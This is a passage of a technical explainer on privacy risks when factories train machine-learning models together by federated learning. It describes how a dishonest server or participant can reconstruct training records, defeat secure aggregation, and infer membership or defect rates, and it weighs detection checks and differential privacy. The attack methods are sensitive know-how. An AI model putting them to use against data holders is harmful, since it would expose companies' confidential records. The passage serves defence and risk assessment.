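| 30 | 99.1% | 1.38% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.23% |

The attack fully recovered every batch of photographs within ten rounds. It also recovered over 98% of a batch of 512 small photographs from a network that begins with convolutional layers, a result that matters for vibration models.

Diana and colleagues write that the older method already fails at a batch of 64, meaning that it did not recover the whole batch. On the phone data, it still recovered 24% of the 64 records in one round and 98% after 50, which most plants would consider a serious leak. The parallel-lines method recovered all 64 records of the same batch in five rounds.

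A factory takes part in every round, so the number of rounds is not an obstacle. The other conditions are more restrictive. The client must send one gradient computed over all its records, and it must use the same records each time. If a plant drew a different random batch in every round, the server probably could not keep track of which gaps were occupied.

### Certified records and numerical targets

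The 2025 attack cannot distinguish a gap that holds one record from a gap that holds two very close together. It stops at a minimum distance that the attacker must choose in advance, and it reconstructs any records closer together than that as a plausible mixture. Records from a pump in steady operation would often be that close.

In April 2026, Diana and colleagues removed this weakness with the attack in *No More Guessing*. The server splits a gap into narrower ones and changes the weights of the last layer before the next round. If a narrow gap holds one record, the new weights can only scale that record's contribution. If it holds two, the new weights change the proportions in which they are mixed. The server therefore checks whether it can rebuild the old gap's total by scaling and adding the new parts. If it can, each part holds a single record, with probability 1 so long as no record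 in the gap is an exact combination of the others.

They tried this on 2,048 Californian census records, with a network that predicts income. The server recovered all the records within 11 rounds and could confirm in the twelfth that they were right. The 2025 attack took 20 rounds, even with the ideal minimum distance. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart. On house sales with 18 features each, the new attack recovered everything within 11 rounds. The 2025 attack, with a badly chosen minimum distance, found at most 1,000 records and added some 420 false ones. On the phone data, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering every record.

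The new attack also recovers numerical targets, which Diana and colleagues believe no earlier attack could provably do. Once the server has a record's readings, only the target is unknown, so the server can search for the value that would have produced the observed gradient. If the loss is squared error, only one value fits. Models that predict tool wear in micrometres or remaining life in hours are therefore exposed too.

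Ordinary local training weakens the attack without stopping it. These are the shares of 1,024 census records that the server recovered after 30 rounds of FedAvg:

| Passes over the data | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 25% | 39% | 53% |

The certificate also became less reliable. In the worst settings, about a fifth of the records the server accepted were false. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the local steps hardly moved the lines. A faster rate would presumably have hindered the attack more, but a vendor that supplies the training program can set the rate.

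### Ways around secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from a server that follows the protocol. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a dishonest server can make the sum consist of a single update by sending different models to different clients. In the example of the three plants whose updates were 4, 7 and 2, the server sends plant A the normal model and sends B and C one whose neurons never respond to any input. B and C compute gradients of zero, the masks cancel as they should, and the sum is 4. The attack works with any number of participants, and the server knows whose update it has.

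As a countermeasure, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that clients verify that they all received the same model. This would be hard with millions of phones, but three plants could each compute a short fingerprint of the weights and compare fingerprints by email or telephone. The comparison has to bypass the server, which could alter the fingerprints. The plants could also build the check into the protocol by deriving each mask from both the shared secret and the fingerprint. The masks would then cancel only between plants that had received the same model.

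A server can also control every device in a round except the victim's, in an attack described by Shi and colleagues. It already knows the updates its own devices send, so it can subtract them from the sum, leaving the victim's update. This also defeats shared noise, because the server's devices add none and the victim's update is protected only by the victim's own share.

Plants that have signed a contract with each other know who the participants are and can refuse to train with anyone else. This protection is weaker if each machine counts as a client, because a vendor could register fake pumps more easily than fake companies. The federation should therefore set a minimum number of independent companies per round. Each plant could also add the full amount of noise itself, instead of only a share of it.

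The server can also work out a participant's update by tracking who takes part in each round. If the updates from A, B and C sum to 13, and those from A and B sum to 11 when C is absent and the model and training data are unchanged, C's update was 2. Shi and colleagues report that an attack built on this principle worked with up to 1,000 users who came and went at random, while the server kept the model fixed. A plant can protect itself by refusing to train on the same weights twice.

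None of these precautions helps if the server sends the same altered model to everyone. Diana and colleagues expect their attack to recover all the clients' records from the sum, given enough rounds, though without showing which client each came from. That anonymity offers little protection in a small federation, because the size of a pump may identify its owner.

### When another participant is the attacker

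Encrypting the updates does not protect them from the other participants, who all receive the shared model. With only two plants, either can work out the other's update from that model. In a larger group, subtracting one round's model from the next gives only the average of everybody's updates. Wilson (2025), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, tested how much this average reveals.

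Wilson's attacker follows the protocol and treats all the clients as one large client whose records it has to guess. Each client held 16 photographs and trained for three steps on the same batch. With two, four or eight clients, the attacker recovered recognisable photographs, although the quality fell as the group grew. With 16 clients, only some of the photographs were still good. The attacker needs the learning rate and the total number of photographs, but it can find both values by adjusting them until its own photographs, which are part of the average, come out correctly.

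These conditions favour the attacker, since the batches were small and the attack came after the first round. But they also resemble those of a few factories with a few dozen labelled faults each. Wilson warns that the risk is greatest in cross-silo groups, which often form because each member has too little data.

A participant can also interfere with training. Yue and colleagues start from the finding that models leak most early in training, and propose a client that slows training by sending bad updates. In their tests with ten clients, a client that reversed the direction of its updates cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 81.4% to 48.1% and made the reconstructions more accurate.

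In one comparison, the lowest average reconstruction error was 0.29 on digits and 0.33 on pictures of clothing. A plain grey picture would score about 0.31 and 0.35 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The printed examples show recognisable shapes, but the errors are weak evidence of a serious leak.

Yue and colleagues also found that defences can backfire, in some cases making the attacker's reconstructions 10 to 15% better than with no defence. Discarding updates that look abnormal leaves fewer clients in the average, and adding noise slows training, which keeps the model in its leakier early stage for longer. The result for noise is hard to interpret, because the strongest noise had an epsilon of 1.2, which limits what any attacker can learn about a single picture. The lower error probably means that the guesses moved closer to a typical picture.

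The survey by Shi and colleagues describes a more selective attack. The malicious client trains its own copy of the model to misclassify one kind of record, and clients that hold such records then send large corrections. In a factory federation, a rival could train its copy to classify cracked bearings as healthy, and the plant with cracked bearings would contribute most to the next update. The attack has worked on photographs in batches of 8 to 32.

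A rival that does this also damages a model it presumably wants to use. The other plants would have a good chance of noticing if they tested every shared model on records they had held back, as the airlines did in the study by Landau and colleagues. Listening passively does the rival no harm and leaves no sign, so it seems the more likely threat.

### Are altered models easy to spot?

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that altered models cannot be both effective and hard to notice. Some attacks insert an extra layer at the start of the network. Standard software for loading weights then either stops with an error or ignores the extra layer, so the attack fails even if the client takes no precautions. This holds only if the plant's own software defines the network. If the vendor supplies the whole program, the extra layer may look like part of the product.

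Other attacks keep the network's structure and change its weights. The server can set convolutional filters to pass data through unchanged, which a client can detect by comparing the largest weight in each filter with the sum of the others. The parallel lines are even easier to find, because a layer of 1,000 neurons with identical weights does not arise in normal training. In most of its tests, the 2025 attack also put constants of 10²⁵ in the last layer. The 2026 version uses more ordinary numbers and changes them every round, which Diana and colleagues say makes it harder to detect, but the neurons in the first layer still have identical weights. Their attack assumes that clients apply the model without checking it. A few lines of code would expose the attack, so the sceptics are right about these attacks.

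Their position is weaker against alterations that the server learns by training. In an attack called SEER, the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, which can extract one image with a chosen property from a batch of 512. The weights contain no regular pattern to find. SEER's inventors had also proposed a test that flags gradients dominated by one record, and they designed SEER to pass it. Wang and Li found that the test also misses the older inserted-layer attack, because that attack exposes many records at once and none dominates.

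Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each record using averages over the whole batch, and on clients taking a single training step. They found that other kinds of normalisation and several local steps make it much less effective. Many convolutional networks still use batch normalisation, so a plant should check its own model.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients can effectively detect four recent attacks, including SEER, without any change to the protocol. The inventors had claimed or implied that these attacks were hard to detect. The client checks the weights for improbable patterns and runs the model on its own data to look for odd changes in the loss and gradients. It only needs to store the model it trained in its last round.

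Both groups tested their detectors on known attacks, and an attacker can read their papers. SEER has shown that a server can train a model to pass a particular test. But a vendor would have to pass every test that any of its customers might run, in every round of the attack, and it could lose those customers if it were caught once. Detection therefore deters a vendor more than an intruder, who may need only a few rounds and has no customers to lose.

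### What a plant could check

A plant can run most of these checks before it trains on a model, and withhold its update if one of them fails.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the network from the plant's own description and refuse other layers | Inserted layers | Altered weights |
| Compare fingerprints of the weights with the other plants | Different models for different plants | One altered model sent to everyone |
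| Look for first-layer neurons with matching weights and filters that change nothing | Parallel lines | Alterations learned by training |
| Run the model on held-back records and compare the loss with the last round | Alterations that spoil the predictions | Alterations that preserve them |
| Compare the participants and training settings with the contract | Fake plants, unusual learning rates | A real participant who colludes with the server |

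The plant should also keep every model it receives. For a model the size of ENN's, this takes about 116 MB per round at four bytes per parameter, or 46 GB for 400 rounds. When researchers publish a better detector, the plant can run it on the stored models. The plant will also have evidence if it needs to make a claim against the operator.

Plants could also train without receiving models from the server. They would agree on a starting model, encrypt their updates homomorphically under a jointly held key, and apply the decrypted total to their own copies. A dishonest server could still return one plant's update in place of the total, which would expose that update to the other plants but not to the server. The main obstacle is commercial. The operator would never see the finished model, so a vendor that hopes to sell it is unlikely to agree.

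## Does the finished model reveal its training data?

Masks can hide a plant's updates from the server, but they can't hide the shared model, because every participant receives it. Anyone who holds the model can test it on their own computer for as long as they like. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record, or a particular machine's data, was in the training set. Property inference means working out a fact about a participant's data as a whole, such as its defect rate.

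### Why a low error is a clue

Part of what a model learns comes from general patterns, such as hot bearings wearing faster, and carries over to other pumps. The rest comes from fitting accidents of the particular training records, such as sensor noise. A model therefore tends to predict its training records slightly better than new ones, and the simplest attack relies on this:

1. The attacker obtains a candidate record, with its readings and the measured result.
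2. The attacker runs the readings through the model and compares the prediction with the result.
3. If the error is below a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

The weakness of this test is that some records are easy for any model. A pump in steady operation is predictable whether or not the model has seen it, while an overheated bearing is hard to predict even after training. Attackers therefore compare the model with a reference model, which does the same job but has not seen the candidate record. In this example the errors are in units of wear:

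| Record | Shared model's error | Reference model's error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady running, not used in training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Overheated bearing, used in training | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The ratio used as a test in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* (Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau, 2026) picks out the right record, whereas a plain threshold would pick out the wrong one.

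More thorough attackers train many reference models, known as shadow models, some with the candidate record and some without it. They then check which group the shared model resembles. If $s$ is the shared model's error on the record, the score is

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{record used})}{p(s \mid \text{record not used})}$$

Suppose the shadow models trained on the overheated bearing have an average error of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the others have an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both groups follow bell curves, an error of 0.12 is about 69 times as likely in the first group as in the second.

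The best membership inference attacks train hundreds of shadow models. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with less than 5% of the computation. The computation needed is no great obstacle in industry anyway, because many maintenance models are small.

### What a participant gains by watching every round

An outside customer sees only the final version of a model. According to *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an attacker inside a federation can also use gradients, the model's intermediate calculations and all its earlier versions. A participant who saves each version can track how the model's error on a candidate record changes from round to round.

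Early versions of the model may be the most useful to an attacker. In experiments with handwritten digits, *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) found that updates computed with and without a particular record were easy to tell apart at the start of training and grew more similar later.

Participants also get a reference model, because the server sends them the starting weights. If those weights come from training on public data, which a plant might prefer in order to hinder gradient inversion, a participant can use them to measure how well a similar model predicts the candidate record before it is trained on any plant's data. Taleb and colleagues tested this situation, and their attack worked much better than on models trained from scratch.

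### Why false alarms matter more than accuracy

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. A test correctly flags 5% of the training records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 5 training records and 9 others, so only 5 of its 14 flags are correct.

Accuracy does not show this. The test is right for 896 of the 1,000 records, but a test that always answered "not a member" would be right for 900. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It averages over all thresholds, including those at which the test would wrongly label half of the non-members as members.

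Researchers therefore increasingly report the share of members a test catches (true positives) when it wrongly flags a low, fixed share of non-members (false positives). If the test in the example caught the same 5 members at 0.1% false positives, it would wrongly flag about one record, so most of the records it flagged would be members.

The proportion of members among the candidates also matters. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members. With 500 of each, the original test would flag 25 members and 5 non-members, which looks far more impressive. A rival who tests many recordings in the hope that some are members would get less reliable results than the researchers.

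### Forecasting models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of these attacks on models of numerical time series. The attacks targeted six types of forecasting model, trained on brain recordings (EEG) from 32 patients and heart recordings (ECG) from 600. The attacker knew some of the training records and some records from outside the training set, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

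Their idea was to compare more than the size of the error. They also compared the trend and the repeating cycles in the forecast with those in the true readings, since forecasting models learn mainly these. The table gives the share of members caught at 1% false positives, when the model forecast five steps ahead:

| Model | Parameters | EEG, error only | EEG, best attack | ECG, error only | ECG, best attack |
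| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | 800 | 3% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| TCN | 1,000 | 23% | 43% | 1% | 2% |
| LSTM | 34,000 | 18% | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| NFT | 130,000 | 20% | 42% | 1% | 3% |
| TimesNet | 160,000 | 2% | 8% | 3% | 36% |
| PatchTST | 3,000,000 | 7% | 63% | 34% | 99% |

The largest model leaked most on both datasets, but on the EEG data the second smallest leaked nearly as much as far larger ones. The small model's result may be an artefact, because the attacker's classifier could have learned to recognise the patients. Only about 14 patients' brain recordings went into training, the classifier was given other recordings from the same patients, and some of its inputs described only the true readings, not the model. The same small model leaked almost nothing on the ECG data, which had about 255 patients in training.

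In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tried this attack under a stricter limit of 0.1% false positives, and it identified almost no one in the training data. They then designed stronger attacks and tested them on EEG recordings and on the hourly electricity use of Portuguese households. Each model trained on data from 20 people or households and forecast 20 steps ahead. The researchers stopped training as soon as the error on separate validation data stopped falling, which limits overfitting.

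### From single records to whole machines

Johansson and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell that a person or household had contributed any data. They cut each household's series into 14,881 overlapping windows and treated each window as a record. One record gives only weak evidence of membership, but an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. If each of 50 independent records made membership 1.1 times as likely, together they would make it 117 times as likely. Overlapping windows are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller, but it is still large.

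They compared an attacker who held the data of every household that might have been in the training set with one who held data only from other households. These are the shares caught by the best attack in each case, at 0.1% false positives for records and none for users:

| Data | Forecasting model | Records, candidates' data | Users, candidates' data | Records, others' data | Users, others' data |
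| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | LSTM | 4.8% | 38% | 1.3% | 9% |
| Electricity | N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% | 0.9% | 13% |
| EEG | LSTM | 3.8% | 41% | 2.1% | 19% |
| EEG | N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% | 2.4% | 42% |

A rival, with data only from other plants, would usually be in a weaker position than a pump maker that already monitors every customer's pumps.

The absence of false positives is weak evidence that the attack's false positive rate is low, because each run had only 20 non-members. A threshold set just above the highest score of 20 non-members would wrongly flag about one new non-member in 21.

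In the same experiments, attacks on whole users remained strong when the attacker had only a small fraction of the user's records. Longer forecasts leaked more about single records, and training on more households reduced the leak. A federation of plants is small by comparison, since *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical cross-silo group at 5 to 10 clients. If each client contributes only a few machines, the model may have learned from fewer sources than the household model did.

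These forecasting models were all trained on pooled data, not with federated learning. However, there is no obvious reason why averaging model weights from a few plants would remove the leakage measured in these experiments.

### Filling in a missing day

Taleb and colleagues studied models that fill gaps in meter readings. They used data from 5,567 London households and 1,479 buildings. An attacker hides one day in a month of readings, has the model fill it in, and compares the result with a reference model's.

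For SAITS, a model trained from scratch on the household data, the attack identified 26% of members at a 10% false-positive rate. When the developers had started from a public model and trained it further on private data, the attack identified 75%. The simple low-error test identified 11% and 12%, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. But a 10% false-positive rate is generous, since among the 1,000 records with 100 members, an attack with a 75% detection rate would flag 75 members and 90 non-members.

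The next experiment is more worrying for a plant. The attacker has most of a household's readings but is missing half a day. The model fills the gap, and the attacker looks for peaks in the result, which could come from an oven or a person coming home. With the best of three models, the attacker found 92% of the half-hours at or near a real peak, and 80% of the half-hours flagged were correct. With an otherwise identical model trained on other households, the figures were 57% and 45%.

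The difference must come largely from what the model had memorised. It probably overstates the risk to a typical household, because Taleb and colleagues tested households for which the membership attack had already succeeded. In a factory, if a supplier removed an awkward shift from the machine data it sent a customer but had used that shift to train a shared model, the customer could try the same thing.

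### What membership would tell a rival

Knowing that a machine's data was in a training set matters when the data in that set has something in common that the owner wants to hide. Knowing that an ordinary hour of pump data was included reveals very little. But models that predict remaining life, like the one the six airlines trained, learn from machines that ran until they failed. If an insurer has a few weeks of readings from a compressor and can show that the compressor was in such a dataset, it knows that the compressor failed.

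The same goes for a model trained only on one type of fault, such as a cracked gear tooth. A service contractor who once recorded a competitor's gearbox could learn that the gearbox later had a cracked tooth, even if the contractor never saw the recording of the fault. The contractor would need to show that the training data included recordings from that machine, not that it included a specific recording, and the experiments with households suggest that this is easier.

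A company may want to keep its participation in training secret. If a carmaker's supplier trains a welding model with a rival carmaker, evidence that a particular welding robot contributed data would reveal the relationship.

### Defect rates and production volumes

A single record may be years old by the time a rival identifies it, but a plant's defect rate, output or product mix describes the whole business. A customer who learns that a supplier's defect rate is 6% rather than 2% can demand a lower price or more inspections. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) similarly describes the overall properties of any dataset as confidential when they relate to proprietary information.

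*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) explains that researchers usually define property inference as telling two possibilities apart. For example, an attacker may want to know whether 2% or 6% of the training records came from defective parts. The attacker trains one group of shadow models on data with 2% defects and another on data with 6%, queries them all, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their answers. The attacker then applies the classifier to the real model's answers. A special case is testing whether the training data contained any records with a given property, such as the use of a banned material.

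The defect rate is especially exposed when the model predicts defects. In a simple classifier, the bias gradient is the average difference between the predicted probability and the label. Training ends when that average is about zero, so the average predicted probability over the training records roughly equals their defect rate.

Suppose plants A and B train such a model on 300 and 100 records, and plant B uses shadow models to estimate that the combined defect rate was 5%, or 20 defective parts among the 400. Plant B knows that 2 of those were its own, so plant A had 18 in 300, or 6%. With ten plants, the same calculation would give only the average defect rate of the other nine. Plant A could also have hidden its defect rate by training on equal numbers of good and defective parts, which is common practice when defects are rare.

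Learning a plant's production volume may not require an attack. FedAvg weights plants by their record counts, so a plant that creates one record per part reports how many parts it made along with its update. Secure aggregation can hide the individual counts, or the plants can agree to use equal weights.

Researchers have inferred several kinds of property in this way:

| Property | What the attacker used |
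| --- | --- |
| Share of men and women in the training data | A model that classifies race |
| Whether training data included Google traffic | The parameters of a classifier |
| The type of car a client owns | Images produced by the client's own model |
| How a client's records divide among the classes | Federated training |

Domingo-Ferrer, a critic of these attacks, mentions the traffic example. The car example comes from *FedMeNF* (2025), where the server tries to tell whether a client owns a sedan, an SUV or a coupe. A machine builder could similarly try to tell which type of press a plant runs. *Whispers of Data* (2025) treats inferring the division among classes as a separate kind of attack, which can reveal an institution's preferences. For a model that sorts parts into good and defective, that division gives the defect rate.

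Noise that hides one record does little to hide such a rate, because the rate depends on all the records together.

### Objections

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that most privacy attacks are less effective in practice than the literature suggests. He cites a review that found no membership inference attack that met four conditions at once: the target model is not overfitted, its accuracy is competitive, the attack's results are reliable, and the attack needs a reasonable amount of computation.

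The objection is strong for large models trained on plenty of varied data but weaker for factories. Domingo-Ferrer notes that overfitting can occur early when a very large model trains on a small dataset, and a plant with 50 labelled faults has a small dataset. The models in the Johansson experiments were not badly overfitted, though the better electricity forecaster made errors 24% larger on unseen households than on those in its training data. Plants differ at least as much as households do, so a similar gap would not be surprising.

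He also argues that people can plausibly deny membership, because someone else with the same age, job and postcode might be the one in the data. This works poorly for sensor data, because two machines seldom produce the same hundred readings unless both are idle or running very steadily. A plant could more plausibly deny membership by pointing out that membership tests produce false positives.

The attacker needs a candidate record, which rules out most outsiders but not vendors, contractors, former employees or customers. Someone who already has all of a plant's readings has little left to learn, but these people may have only some of the data and want to know more. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) studies attackers who know only part of a record, and describes an earlier attack that needs only a range of values. The attacker draws samples from the range, tests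 each one and combines the scores. Johansson and colleagues also point to work on language models in which the attacker had other data from the same user but none of the training records.

Domingo-Ferrer's argument about reconstruction is stronger. An attacker could in principle recover the whole training set by testing every possible record for membership, but this is infeasible if a record contains 64 or more bits of uncertainty. A day of 96 readings would contain 96 bits even if each reading were so predictable that it added only one, so a rival cannot rebuild a plant's sensor series from the finished model by trial and error.

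He considers property inference a minor risk because a general fact about a dataset reveals little about any one person in it. He makes an exception for a federated client, such as a phone, whose data concern one or a few people. Factories fit that exception well, since a client's data usually concern one company and the general fact is what the company wants to hide.

### What leaks from a sum

Secure aggregation does protect individual messages. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a membership attack on clients' updates. In one test, 70% of the records the attack flagged as members were members. Masking the updates cut this to about 50%, no better than random guessing.

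However, *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sum can reveal membership even in one round, because other clients' updates hide a client's update poorly when the updates have many dimensions. Suppose the other plants' updates act like random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every number, and one record shifts every number by 0.005. The shift in any single number would be too small to detect. But an attacker who has the candidate record can calculate the direction of each shift and add up the evidence. Over a million independent numbers, the combined shift is five standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Over 10,000 numbers it is only half a standard deviation, so a small model would hide the record much better.

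Kerkouche and colleagues showed that an observer can also work out whose data it was. They simulated 50 clients, ten of whom took part in each of 300 rounds, and gave five clients a particular image. The attacker had similar images and knew who took part in each round, but saw only the sum of their updates. It trained a detector for signs of the image, applied it to each sum and used the changes in who took part to separate the clients' contributions. Unlike the server that worked out plant C's update by subtracting one round's sum from another's, this attacker did not need the model to stay fixed. The F1 score for identifying the five clients reached 0.86 in one test, but fell when clients had more records or when there were more clients.

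The calculation depends on the participants changing from round to round, and it needs about twice as many rounds as clients to work well. If every plant takes part in every round, the attacker cannot separate one plant from another in this way. If one plant is offline, all of them should therefore skip the round. Full participation hides only which plant a record came from. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that infer participants' private properties from the shared model even when secure aggregation is in place.

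Plants can measure some of this before they release a model. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) presents a system for hospitals that uses secure aggregation, then runs a membership attack on the combined result to measure what it reveals about a donor. Plants can do the same with Koren's method, which needs some known training records and some the model has never seen. A plant has both if it keeps a few machines' data out of training. If it finds its own machines easy to recognise, it can ask for a smaller model, fewer rounds or added noise before the vendor sells the model to anyone else.

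## Can a few factories afford formal privacy guarantees?

A plant that finds its machines easy to recognise in a shared model can ask for noise to be added under differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of data can change what the federation releases. More noise is needed when the unit is larger or the federation has fewer units. Factories face both problems, because the information they want to hide usually spans all of a plant's records and a typical group has 5 to 10 members.

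### Choosing the unit of privacy

Suppose a bearing runs at about 96 °C for two hours and a sensor records the temperature every minute. A guarantee that covers one reading limits what the model reveals about the value at 14:37, but an attacker who learns the values at 14:36 and 14:38 can guess it. The guarantee also weakens for longer events. With delta at 0, an epsilon of 0.1 for one reading becomes 12 for all 120, which would let an attacker become practically certain that the bearing had overheated. Chen and Zhu (2026) note in *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* that most guarantees for sequential data consider a change at a single time point and ignore its effect on later readings.

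Forecasting adds a complication because training programs cut a series into overlapping windows. If each window has 24 hours of past readings and 24 hours of future ones, a single hourly reading can appear in 48 windows. In *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual calculation, which treats training records as separate, underestimates the leak from these windows. They derive a correct calculation and extend it to longer stretches of data.

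By their calculation, protecting a whole day of readings is only moderately harder than protecting one. One reading can affect 48 windows, while a full day of 24 consecutive readings can affect 71, about one and a half times as many. Readings scattered through the year are much harder to protect because each affects its own set of windows. Eight of them can affect 384 windows, about as many as two weeks of continuous data.

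A day is a sensible unit if the plant wants to hide one accident. It does not hide anything that happens every day.

| Unit | What the guarantee can hide | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reading | A single odd value | Almost everything, since the neighbouring readings are similar |
| One day | A stoppage or accident on that day | Shift patterns, usual speeds, repeated faults |
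| One machine | That machine's condition and history | Settings and habits that the plant's machines share |
| One plant | The plant's recipe, output and defect rate | What the other plants' data reveal about the industry |

Most trade secrets are in the last row. For example, if a furnace holds every load at 412 °C for 40 minutes, removing any one day of data leaves hundreds of other days that show the same recipe.

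Protecting individual records does little to hide a plant's defect rate. Suppose a plant releases the number of defective parts among its 300 records, and the true number is 18, or 6%. One record can change this count by at most 1. With an epsilon of 1, the standard method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 parts, so the released rate will usually be between 5.5% and 6.5%. Each record is protected, but a customer can still tell that the rate is about 6% and not 2%. Protecting the whole plant at the same epsilon would require noise scaled to a change of 300 parts, with a standard deviation of about 424, which would make the count useless.

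*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* uses the example of an equipment manufacturer that runs the server for its customers, and lists an unusually high failure rate among the facts that updates could reveal. But its privacy guarantee covers individual records, so it does not hide a failure rate.

In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) make a serious argument for protecting single records. When hospitals or banks train together, the people in the records need protection, not the institutions. The paper proposes that each institution set its own per-record epsilon. This works well for hospitals, whose patients each own a small part of the data. A factory's records mostly concern one owner, the company, so protecting them one at a time does not protect that owner.

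### The noise for five plants and for a thousand meters

To protect a whole client, the designers first clip its update to a fixed length, here 1. The standard formula for bell-curve noise then gives the standard deviation to add to each parameter of the sum:

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

Here $C$ is the clipping limit, the maximum length of a client's whole update. With $C = 1$, an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the square root is 4.84 and the noise is about 9.7 per parameter, however many clients take part. The server then divides the sum by the number of clients, so the noise per parameter is about 0.01 in the average of 1,000 smart meters but about 1.9 in the average of five plants. With five plants, the noise in a single parameter is larger than the length of any client's whole update.

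These figures cover one round and one choice of unit, namely everything a client holds. Suppose each of the five plants has 20 machines and contributes three records a day for 100 days. If the designers clip the contribution of each unit to length 1 instead, the same formula gives:

| Federation | Unit | Number of units | Noise on the average, per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five plants | One record | 1,500 | 0.0065 |
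| Five plants | One day at one plant | 500 | 0.019 |
| Five plants | One machine | 100 | 0.097 |
| Five plants | One plant | 5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 meters | One meter | 1,000 | 0.0097 |

Protecting a plant therefore takes 300 times as much noise as protecting a record. The formula assumes that the guarantee compares training with and without the unit. If it instead compares training on the plant's real data with training on different data from the same plant, the sum can change by 2 instead of 1, so the noise doubles.

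Training usually takes many rounds. Under the accounting formula for repeated releases, 100 rounds at this noise level raise epsilon to about 5.5, enough that an attacker could become more than 99% certain that a plant took part. To keep epsilon at 0.5 for the whole training, the noise in each round must be ten times larger, or 19 for five plants. Spreading the training over more rounds does not help. If all 100 updates pointed the same way, they would add up to a length of at most 100, while the noise in that direction would add up to 194, the same ratio as in one round at the original noise level.

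With 100 plants, the noise in the average for one round would fall to 0.097, the same as for 100 machines. A trade association might therefore be able to offer a whole-plant guarantee that five neighbouring firms could not.

### Two participants cannot hide from each other

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but when only two plants take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because both plants need the sum, or a model made from it, to continue training.

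Unequal dataset sizes weaken the protection further. If one plant has 9,000 records and two others have 500 each, FedAvg gives the large plant 90% of the weight, so the average is close to that plant's update. Equal weights would hide that update better but would probably make the model less accurate.

Noise has a similar limit when the plants share the job of adding it. If two plants together produce noise of 9.7, each adds 6.9 and can subtract its own part from the total, so an epsilon of 0.5 against outsiders is about 0.7 against the partner. That loss is modest, but the average of the two updates has noise of 4.8, which makes it useless for training.

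### What the noise costs in accuracy

No study in the table below combines data from real factories, a few clients and a privacy guarantee for a whole plant. The closest studies each meet some of these conditions.

| Study | Task | Clients | Unit | Epsilon | Effect on accuracy | Attack run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* | Small public datasets, none industrial | 4 | One record | 3.7 in total | F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.73 on one dataset and from 0.96 to 0.60 on another | No |
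| Schuchardt and colleagues | Electricity forecasts | 321 customers, pooled data | One to eight hourly readings | 4 in total | Error rose from 0.058 to 0.061 for one reading and 0.066 for eight | No |
| Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues (2025) | Forecasts of COVID-19 cases | 400 counties | One county | 2 in total | Average error rose from 16% to 21% | No |
| Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026) | Forecasts of electricity use | 200, with 20 per round | One household's update | 0.5 to 8 per round | No comparison without noise | Yes |

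The four-client results come from tests in which each client had only a few dozen records. The same paper also tests its method on simulated pump faults, with four clients and 1,600 training records in total. Two of the three private methods came close to the noise-free model as epsilon rose to 0.2 per round, though all three performed poorly at 0.01. The larger number of records probably explains much of this result, since hiding one record among 400 can take much less noise than hiding one among 40. Both tests protected only individual records.

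For electricity, Schuchardt and colleagues found that protecting one reading adds almost no error. By their calculation, protecting a full day should add about as little, since the errors for one and for two scattered readings were the same. But with eight scattered readings protected, the best private model had an error of 0.066, while a standard statistical method that learned nothing from other customers had an error of 0.064 without noise. A utility that wanted this level of protection would do better to skip the shared model. Protecting a customer's whole three-year series would be much harder.

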